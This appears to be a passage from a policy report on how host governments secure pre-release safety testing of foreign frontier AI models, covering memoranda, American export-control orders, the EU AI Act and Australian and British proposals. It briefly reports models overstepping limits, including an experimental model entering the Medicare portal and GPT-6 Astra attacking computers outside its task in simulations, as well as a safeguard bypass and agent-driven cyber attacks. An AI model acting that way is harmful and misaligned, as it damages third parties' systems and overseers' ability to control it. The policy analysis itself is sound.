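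None of the published texts requires a company to explain a refusal or a minister to report one to parliament. The British public learned from journalists of the missing access in 2024 and of the interruption in 2026. Members of Parliament could not have known from the memoranda that anything had gone wrong, because there was no agreed number of tests to compare with what AISI received.

Most of these agreements also come with investment. The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says 'exploring' Australia data centre investments* led with the possible data centres, and reported that Australian artists accuse Anthropic and other AI companies of pushing for weaker copyright laws. In Britain, DSIT (2025) announced the Google DeepMind memorandum in a press release that also advertised £24.25 billion of private technology investment in a single month, although the memorandum contains no financial commitments.

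A government that wants the data centre has a reason to keep quiet if the testing stops. In Australia, the same department signed the memorandum, seeks the investment and houses the AI Safety Institute. Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic, because its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. This does not show that either government has been lenient with Anthropic, but a memorandum that covered only testing would be easier to judge by its results.

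### Clauses that would make an agreement stronger

A precise memorandum would still be unenforceable, but people could tell if either side broke it. They could easily check whether a developer had given 30 days' access to a named version of its system, whereas a promise of "technical exchanges" is so vague that it is almost impossible to break. The wording below is illustrative.

| Clause | Possible wording | Where the idea comes from |
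|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer tells the institute 30 days before releasing a frontier model, or before using one internally with reduced safeguards | Adapts an American executive order; the extension to internal use is an inference from the Medicare case |
| Minimum testing time | The institute has at least 20 working days with a version close to the final one | Inference from AISI's short testing windows |
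| Access level | The institute can see the model's raw reasoning and can test it with and without safeguards | Builds on RUSI's access levels |
| Publication | The institute may publish its findings; the developer may ask it to remove secrets but has no veto | Adapts METR's terms at Anthropic |
| Refusal | The developer gives written reasons within five working days, and the minister informs parliament | Inference from the British interruptions |
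| Incidents | The developer notifies a named office within three days of discovering an incident that affects the country | Singapore's K. Shanmugam has called for prompt sharing; the deadline is an inference |

Notice of a release has to come with time to test the model. The American order of June 2026 calls for agreements to test models up to 30 days before wider release, according to Information Age, and an earlier version reportedly allowed 90. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that allowed three would comply. The full 30 days would be enough for 16 complete runs in sequence at GPT-6 Astra's median speed on the Zero Energy range. Developers will object that a fixed testing period delays their release while competitors go ahead. An agreement could permit an urgent release if the developer explains why, and the institute could continue testing afterwards.

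The access clause would prevent arguments about what "priority technical access" means. Smart Thinking's summary of the RUSI report on secure access lists shared terms for black-box, grey-box and white-box access among the report's main recommendations. A memorandum could use those terms but would have to list which parts of each level the institute gets. Asking for a version without safeguards would not be unusual, because the American government's testers frequently receive such versions.

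The main difficulty with publication is timing, because findings that come as late as AISI's on GPT-6 Astra do not help anyone choosing a model in the first weeks after release. The institute could agree to publish a short summary on release day and the details once the developer has fixed any flaw that an attacker could use.

The incident clause needs a reporting deadline in days. Koh reports that Sellitto told reporters in Singapore that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it "responsibly can". OpenAI could have claimed to meet that standard during the four weeks it said nothing about the Medicare intrusion.

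A government can carry out half of the refusal clause without a developer's consent. A minister can promise parliament a yearly list of the models the institute asked to test, which ones it received and how long it had with each. If a company's reasons for refusing are secret, a committee can hear them in private. The other clauses require the developer's agreement, but Google has already accepted a fixed term, and Anthropic allows METR to publish without a veto. The Australian memorandum allows for "separate arrangements" on particular subjects. Australia could use one to agree testing terms with Anthropic without renegotiating the rest of the memorandum, and could make it a binding contract if the company were willing.

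## When the developer's home government controls access

A binding contract with Anthropic would give Australia a claim against the company, but little protection if the American government ordered the company to withhold a model. The American government issued such an order in June 2026. In September, it reportedly asked two developers to keep new models from AISI until its own testers had seen them. Officials eased both restrictions within weeks.

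### The American testing agreements

The American government had already arranged to see new models early. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to their models before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made agreements with CAISI in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

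These agreements are voluntary. Members of Congress have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none has passed. Formally, CAISI therefore depends on the developers' consent much as AISI does, but it is part of a government that can give those developers orders.

A company could give both institutes the same model on the same day, so they compete for time only if the American government insists on finishing first. In that case, if American testers used all 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows and the company released the model the next day, AISI would have no time to test it before release.

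### The June order

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. RUSI reported that he told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including customers who used them through large cloud platforms.

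Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange four days later. A minister said that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both models before their release. Another speaker said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. Early access had let AISI study the models but did not keep them available to British users.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, the more specialised model. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards. The reported trigger for the order was a way round the safeguards that exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

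The American government had not published criteria for such an order, and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

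The heads of several national institutes discussed the order at a meeting in Seoul in July. In *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, says delegates wanted earlier access to relevant American government information before any similar action. Advance notice would let an institute finish its tests or warn users, but it would not keep the model available. Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

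### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Much of what the public knows about the British episode comes from people who would not give their names.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who has said so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | Anthropic and AISI, publicly |
| Before 3 September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra | AISI, publicly |
| Early September | Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI at the American government's request | Unnamed British officials, as a suspicion |
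| Reported 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until American officials have tested them | An unnamed American official and another unnamed source; an unnamed British official confirmed the report |
| Reported 11 October | The American government drops the request | The Telegraph; Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately comment |
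| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | AI minister Kanishka Narayan, publicly |

Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic limits it to approved partners in Project Glasswing. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The government therefore had some part in access decisions, but this does not prove that it told Anthropic to exclude AISI. British ministers were already worried about losing access. According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of that risk.

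Politico reported the wider request on 24 September and traced it to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. American testers may have gone first each time and still left AISI time to test before launch, but nobody has published the dates that would show whether this happened.

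On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly presents these as the models the White House wanted to review. If they were, and if the companies complied, AISI lost the chance to find problems before release, though it could test the public versions after launch like any other customer.

In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said the government had worked with the American government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he mentioned talks at the United Nations in New York and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Stan (2026) notes in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that The Telegraph also credited Narayan's lobbying.

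Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Gemini test does not show that the request had ended. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

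The best later evidence is *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), dated 1 December 2026. It covers versions with their cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot get, so OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI. But the results do not prove that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, because the public version had come out two weeks earlier, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI plans to run other companies' models on the same cyber range. A result for a new Mythos model would be better evidence that AISI can again test Anthropic's most restricted models.

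### How a home government can block access

Export-control law is the strongest of these tools. The American government used to apply it mainly to physical goods such as chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a rule covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with better terms for 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. It kept the underlying powers, which come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations.

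The Commerce Department used those powers in June 2026 by sending an "is-informed" letter. The department told one company that it needed a licence to provide particular models to any foreign person, rather than publishing a rule for everybody. It could then exempt selected people or organisations, as it did two weeks later.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who say this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. American law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of software on an American server as an export. A court might have rejected the new interpretation, but a lawsuit would probably have taken much longer than 19 days.

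A government could also agree to test a model quickly if the developer promised not to share it with other governments until the tests were finished. Press accounts of the May agreements mention no such promise, but leading developers have reportedly given the American government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that lets companies use such models before release, and reports confusion over who belongs to it. The administration has also declined to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A foreign institute therefore has trouble finding out which rules keep it from testing a model.

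An informal request has no legal force, but a developer may expect an order if it refuses. Anthropic had more reason than most developers to avoid another dispute, because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. A request can also be harder for a host government to challenge than an order, because there may be no document to show a court or parliament.

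Security classification could block access to test findings alone. If American testers classified their findings on a model's hacking ability, the developer might be unable to share them with AISI even if it were free to share the model. Classification was not reported as a factor in the British episode.

Much less is public about how China controls access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it imposes its own controls and could restrict its companies' future models, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. They cite no case in which China has withdrawn a model from foreign users. It could not recall weights that an institute had already downloaded, but it could stop companies from publishing new ones. The American government could also restrict access to Chinese models. In July, it was reportedly considering restrictions on open-weight ones, and technology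 companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA defended open models in a joint statement.

### Reasons for letting America test first

The September request's stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government has good reason to want such flaws repaired before more people can use the model to find them.

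Each additional tester also raises the risk of a leak or an accident. After the July incident, American officials could fairly ask AISI to show that it had fixed its controls before it received a stronger model. They also worry about China. In May, Senator Jim Banks wrote to senior officials about the security risks of models such as Mythos and growing competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026).

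These arguments justify a short head start and strict security conditions, but not making an ally wait until after release, when British hospitals running the same operating systems may already be at risk. AISI also has a much larger budget than CAISI, so excluding it could leave some dangers unnoticed before release, which would be bad for Americans too. The US government can insist on going first because the developers are American, but that is not a safety reason.

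### Whether domestic models would help

Woodward and Rogoyski, both of the University of Surrey, see the June order as a warning to every country without a frontier developer. Their argument starts with the use of frontier models in cyber attacks. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If defenders come to need comparable models, a country that can lose access within days has a security problem.

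Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that building a national frontier model to avoid dependence on foreign developers is unrealistic for nearly every country. They cite estimates that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a government that could afford a $300m run this year would need more than $1bn next year to keep up. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3bn to $5bn and needs about 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol, uses about five megawatts.

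A draft paper published without peer review recommends cheaper kinds of independence. It roughly estimates that a country can run open or licensed models on its own machines for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, adapt an open model to a national language for less than $10 million, and pay for independent testing and trained staff with tens of millions a year.

The argument for domestic models is weaker for testing than for supply, because a host country with its own models still has to understand the foreign models that people use or that attackers use against it.

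| Dependence on foreign companies or governments | Would a capable domestic model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Keeping public services running if a foreign model is withdrawn | Yes, for tasks the domestic model does well enough |
| Access to a model's weights and training records | Yes, for the domestic model only |
| Knowing how foreign models behave in local hospitals and banks | No |
| Knowing what attackers can do with foreign models | Only roughly, by comparison |
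| Chips and other computing equipment | No |

Unlike a foreign satellite navigation system, foreign AI models can affect a country even if its own people have stopped using them. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal deliberately, and after it stopped, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with the United States, and a European ship that navigates by Galileo no longer needs to know much about GPS. But if Australia had built its own frontier model, that would not have kept OpenAI's model out of the Medicare portal.

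Building AI at home can also replace one foreign dependence with another. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of its programme. Britain's latest awards are for more modest projects than a rival to Claude or GPT-6. The first two from a £180m procurement programme went to Arondite, which will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword, which will try to make computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

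Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that the June order may have been a one-off, but reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The September request partly supports their prediction, since Washington again intervened between American developers and foreign users. But this time it reportedly only asked, and it relented within weeks under British pressure.

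A domestic model could still help an institute by letting its staff practise on a model whose training they fully understood. A country with a good domestic alternative could also more easily refuse a foreign model that nobody had been allowed to test. But these benefits would not justify the cost of training a frontier model. A country that wants to judge foreign models would get far more from spending the same money on testers and computing.

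### What a host country can still do

Diplomacy seems to have worked for Britain, although it is hard to know whether lobbying or a change of mind in Washington mattered more. Other host countries have less influence. Most have no institute of AISI's standing, and few can get the heads of the leading developers to a royal summit.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. For testing, the most useful exemption would be a standing one for named institutes. The letter of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can write exemptions for trusted partners. An institute that already had one would not have to lobby for it in the next emergency while its testers waited. The US government might reasonably require security checks in return, and it could still revoke the exemption.

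In a more ambitious plan, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to an AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester that November. Any protection the pact might give testers is therefore at least a year away. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, drawing on Politico, reports that he would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what the pact would contain.

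Reciprocal testing gives the home country something in return. AISI and CAISI could test American models together, as they did with Kimi K3, by starting on the same day and sharing their results. American officials would still learn of dangerous flaws as early as they do now. A smaller institute could offer tests in its own languages or on types of industrial equipment that CAISI lacks. A host country has no frontier developer of its own, so it cannot threaten to withhold models in return and has to offer work that the Americans would miss.

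The institute could also send its testers to work on the developer's premises in the United States, but an order like the one in June would still stop them unless they had a licence. Working from AISI's San Francisco office would not have exempted its British staff from the June order.

An institute can still test publicly sold models without permission. Claude Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards for cyber security and biology, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. Tests of Fable 5.1 would therefore reveal little about what the approved American organisations can do with Mythos 5.1. The June order also showed that a model can become unavailable after its release.

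Open-weight models are the most dependable fallback, provided the institute keeps its own copy of the weights and has machines that can run them. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. An institute that could test only Kimi K3 would have seriously underestimated what the closed models could already do.

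## Laws that would oblige foreign developers to permit testing

A host country can avoid depending on a developer's goodwill by making testing a condition of selling there. The European Union already has a law that lets officials demand access to a model. The Australian government announced plans for a law on independent testing on 10 November 2026, and eight days later a committee of the British House of Commons called for one too. Such laws can make it expensive for a company to refuse testing, although they cannot make the US government release a model.

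### Jurisdiction without an office

A country's laws can apply to companies that have no office there. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. A Californian developer that sells subscriptions in Portugal through a website has duties under the Act even if it employs nobody in Europe. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market.

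According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), companies based in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A training run in Texas is largely outside UK jurisdiction, but Parliament can still decide what the company must do before it sells the model to a British hospital.

Fines are harder to collect than to impose. A regulator can pursue the assets of a company's local subsidiary. Without one, it may need help from a court in the company's home country, and courts are generally unwilling to collect another state's fines. In 2024, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €30.5m. Clearview said it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A frontier developer with millions of paying European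 customers has more to lose than Clearview, because a government can order it to stop selling.

Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative. Under Article 54 of the EU Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint one in writing before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, answers officials' requests and can receive orders on the developer's behalf. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the authorities why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

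South Korea has a similar rule for large foreign AI companies. A company with no address or place of business in Korea must appoint a representative if, for example, it has annual revenue of a trillion won or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the largest models. The company is legally responsible if the representative breaks these rules. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, roughly US$20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The ministry can demand documents and inspect premises, but the Act gives it no express right to test a model.

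A representative gives the regulator a contact, but it might be only a law firm with a set of documents, which can't give testers access to a model running on the parent company's servers. The EU Act accounts for this in Article 92. The developer or its representative must supply the information that officials request, but the people legally authorised to act for the company must provide access to the model.

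### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to order evaluations since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. It might order one if it heard that a new American model sometimes attacks computers outside its task, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations.

The European Commission would probably begin by asking for documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand the technical records developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because officials without reliable information about a model cannot tell whether its developer is meeting its duties. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about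 its internal tests and safeguards.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient to show whether the developer is complying. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the independent scientists who advise it. In both cases, it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

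Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left room for dispute about how much access testers could get. The European Commission settled much of this in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can now ask for the model weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. By comparison, METR's terms at Anthropic exclude the model's architecture.

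The Commission has to specify in each decision what it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can set a minimum connection speed, so that a developer cannot comply by offering an interface too slow for the tests to finish. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. This would protect tests that draw on state secrets, but the Commission would then have to watch its own testers for misuse.

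The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts count against a candidate but do not automatically exclude it. This flexibility matters because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo, gained much of it under agreements with the developers. The experts must declare their interests and maintain adequate security. A developer can object to an expert's independence or competence but cannot veto the appointment.

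If the tests raise serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer commits to its own remedy, the Commission can make that commitment binding.

Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum fine would be €600m.

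The Commission would need time to impose a fine. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can ask for extensions and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose the fine, and official steps such as a new request for access restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Leading developers replace their models several times a year, so the fine might concern a model that is no longer in use.

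In emergencies, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures based on an apparent breach of the Act. These can include keeping a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

### What the EU's powers leave out

The AI Office can evaluate a model only on one of the Act's two legal grounds, so it cannot routinely test every frontier model before release. A developer that has supplied good documents and given officials no cause for alarm may never be evaluated. AISI's access is voluntary, so developers are free to end it, but it has sometimes come earlier than the EU's legal access is likely to.

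The Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. OpenAI never sold the model that entered the Medicare portal, so the Commission might not have the power to evaluate a model behind a similar intrusion in Europe. The Commission could still ask how OpenAI trains the models it does sell, and might learn about the experimental one that way.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, covers some of the routine testing. The Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, but lets them do it in-house. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators as well. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early enough and cannot find anyone suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that do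 not sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way.

The developer chooses the evaluators under the code, but the Commission chooses them for an evaluation under Article 92. A good outside test commissioned by the developer may make an official one unnecessary, while a poor one could give the AI Office a reason to run its own.

The Commission's regulation came into force on 10 August, so companies now know how an official evaluation should work. There is much less public evidence of how evaluations work in practice. The process has many steps, so a fine by early December would have been remarkably quick. The first serious dispute will probably be about what counts as "appropriate" access, since a company may accept tests through an interface but refuse to give access to the weights.

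### Australia's proposal

The Australian government's plan grew out of its response to the Medicare intrusion, but it had already decided in July to legislate on AI. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting the standards, and the government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027.

The plan announced on 10 November would require frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, adapt to new standards, report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, notes that the government defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated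 models at the cutting edge. The government has not said whether the legal definition will depend on computing power, capability or revenue, what an evaluator may see, or how many hours or days companies would have to report an incident.

A new Australian regulator would enforce the duties, and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the bills now being written will establish the regulator. The government has promised "significant penalties" but has not given an amount.

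Australia may also create new crimes. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Another proposal would allow criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches. Existing law has so far had little effect on the Medicare case. In November, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

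The EU acted before Australia, although Albanese called Australia "a first mover", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Australia could go further than the EU in one respect, by giving every frontier company a standing duty to allow independent evaluation. The institute could then request a test without first suspecting a breach or a systemic risk. The bill could still weaken this duty, for instance by letting each company choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees.

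The parliamentary committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, makes 46 recommendations, which the government is free to reject. According to the summary in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants independent evaluation and auditing of frontier laboratories, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, more money for the AI Safety Institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. It envisages embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities.

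Developers that train their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. This could become the normal route, because the leading developers train their models outside Australia. It would be cheaper than sending Australians to San Francisco, and it would suit Australia's institute, which is still small. But foreign institutes often depend on developers granting access voluntarily. The law would therefore have to put the duty on the developer, who would still owe Australia a test if a foreign institute could not complete it.

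### The British committee's proposal

Like AISI, Britain's existing regulators cannot insist on a test. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, they cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of a dangerous one. The committee wants a single AI regulator.

In *Guardrails for growth*, the business committee identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a statutory power to access models. It also finds no independent check on companies' safety claims, too little control over models in training or internal use, and no power to stop a deployment. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

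It proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a deployment, and suspend a service already in use. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A significant change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

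The reassessment rule would help keep test results up to date, but the bill would need to define "significant change" carefully. Testers will never finish if every small update counts, but companies will be able to make large changes without a test if the rule covers only models with a new name.

Ministers have kept open the option of legislation. In August, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that Britain could introduce binding rules if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that he also said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Within weeks, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) still went no further than keeping "the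 full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated his approach before a different parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wants international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The statement mentions a cyber-security bill but no law that would require developers to accept AISI's tests.

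### The laws and proposals compared

The table includes South Korea to show how much a law can require of a foreign company without opening its models to testers.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | When testing occurs | Access | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market | When documents are insufficient or officials investigate a systemic risk | From a programming interface to weights and employee-level access | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | In force; evaluation powers since August 2026 |
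| Australian government's plan | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia; definition undecided | Undecided | Independent evaluation; depth undecided | "Significant penalties"; new crimes under consideration | Proposed; bill expected in 2027 |
| Australian committee's final report | Frontier laboratories, including those training abroad | No fixed schedule; embedded evaluators could work continuously | Employee-like | Penalties, amount not given | Recommendation |
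| House of Commons committee's report | Developers of designated high-risk systems | During development, before deployment and after significant changes | "Meaningful access" | Regulator could pause, ban or suspend | Recommendation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative; makers of the largest models have safety duties | No express testing power | Documents and reports | Fines of up to 30m won | In force since January 2026; grace period on fines |

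### When a company would rather leave

A developer that faces a testing law can comply, stay and refuse, or leave the market. If *P* is its yearly profit from local sales, *C* the yearly cost of complying and *F* the expected yearly fine for refusing (the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it), the three choices are worth

- comply: *P* − *C*
- stay and refuse: *P* − *F*
- leave: 0.

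The company will comply with the law if compliance costs less than both the fine and the value of the market to the company.

In the invented example below, a light testing rule costs the developer $10m a year, mostly for staff and a secure interface. A heavy rule costs $25m because the developer also has to build a protected site in the country for tests on the weights.

| | Small market | Large market |
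|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly profit before testing costs | $18m | $900m |
| Profit under the light rule | $8m | $890m |
| Profit under the heavy rule | −$7m | $875m |

Both countries can impose the light rule, but only the large one can impose the heavy rule without giving the company a reason to leave. The small country also has to set a high enough fine for the light rule. If the expected fine is $5m, the company keeps $13m by refusing the test and $8m by complying, so it would refuse. If the expected fine is $12m, it would comply. No fine would make the company comply with the heavy rule in the small country, because leaving would cost it less than complying.

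Very large fines can also drive developers away. If the small country copied the EU's cap of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, a developer with a turnover of $40bn would face a maximum fine of $1.2bn. Even a 2 per cent chance each year of incurring that fine through an unclear rule or an honest error would add $24m a year to the developer's expected costs. It might then leave a market worth $18m even though it intended to obey the law. A small country could avoid this by linking the cap to local revenue, provided the cap stays above the cost of compliance.

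The calculation leaves out some factors that affect a company's decision. A developer may refuse a cheap test in one country because it expects twenty others to demand the same. It may also accept an expensive test to win government contracts, or because a good result from a respected institute helps it sell elsewhere. A company that has already paid for a local data centre will also be slower to leave.

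Developers are more likely to withhold some products from a country than to leave it completely. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but it kept Facebook running there. If Australia requires three weeks of testing before release, a developer may launch in Australia three weeks later than everywhere else. Australians would have to wait, but they would also learn from any problems that appeared abroad in the meantime.

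A developer that withdraws may also return. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, with changes the authority had asked for. Italy belongs to the EU, where other authorities might have followed its lead, so a country acting alone may not get the same result.

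If a company does leave, the host country loses the product and much of its regulator's influence over the company, but remains exposed to attacks from abroad. A small country therefore has good reason to begin with a narrow test that costs the developer little, and to accept suitable tests done elsewhere.

### Delay and orders from home

Because testing takes time, a law that requires approval before every release could delay useful products by weeks. It could also hold back a model that helps defenders fix their software while attackers elsewhere are already using a similar one.

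A law can require testing without requiring approval. It could set a fixed testing period, like the one suggested above for memoranda, after which the developer could release the model unless the regulator ordered it not to. The delay would then be predictable, and an institute that worked slowly would risk not finishing its tests before the release. Open-weight models justify a stricter rule because their release cannot be undone, and the business committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap.

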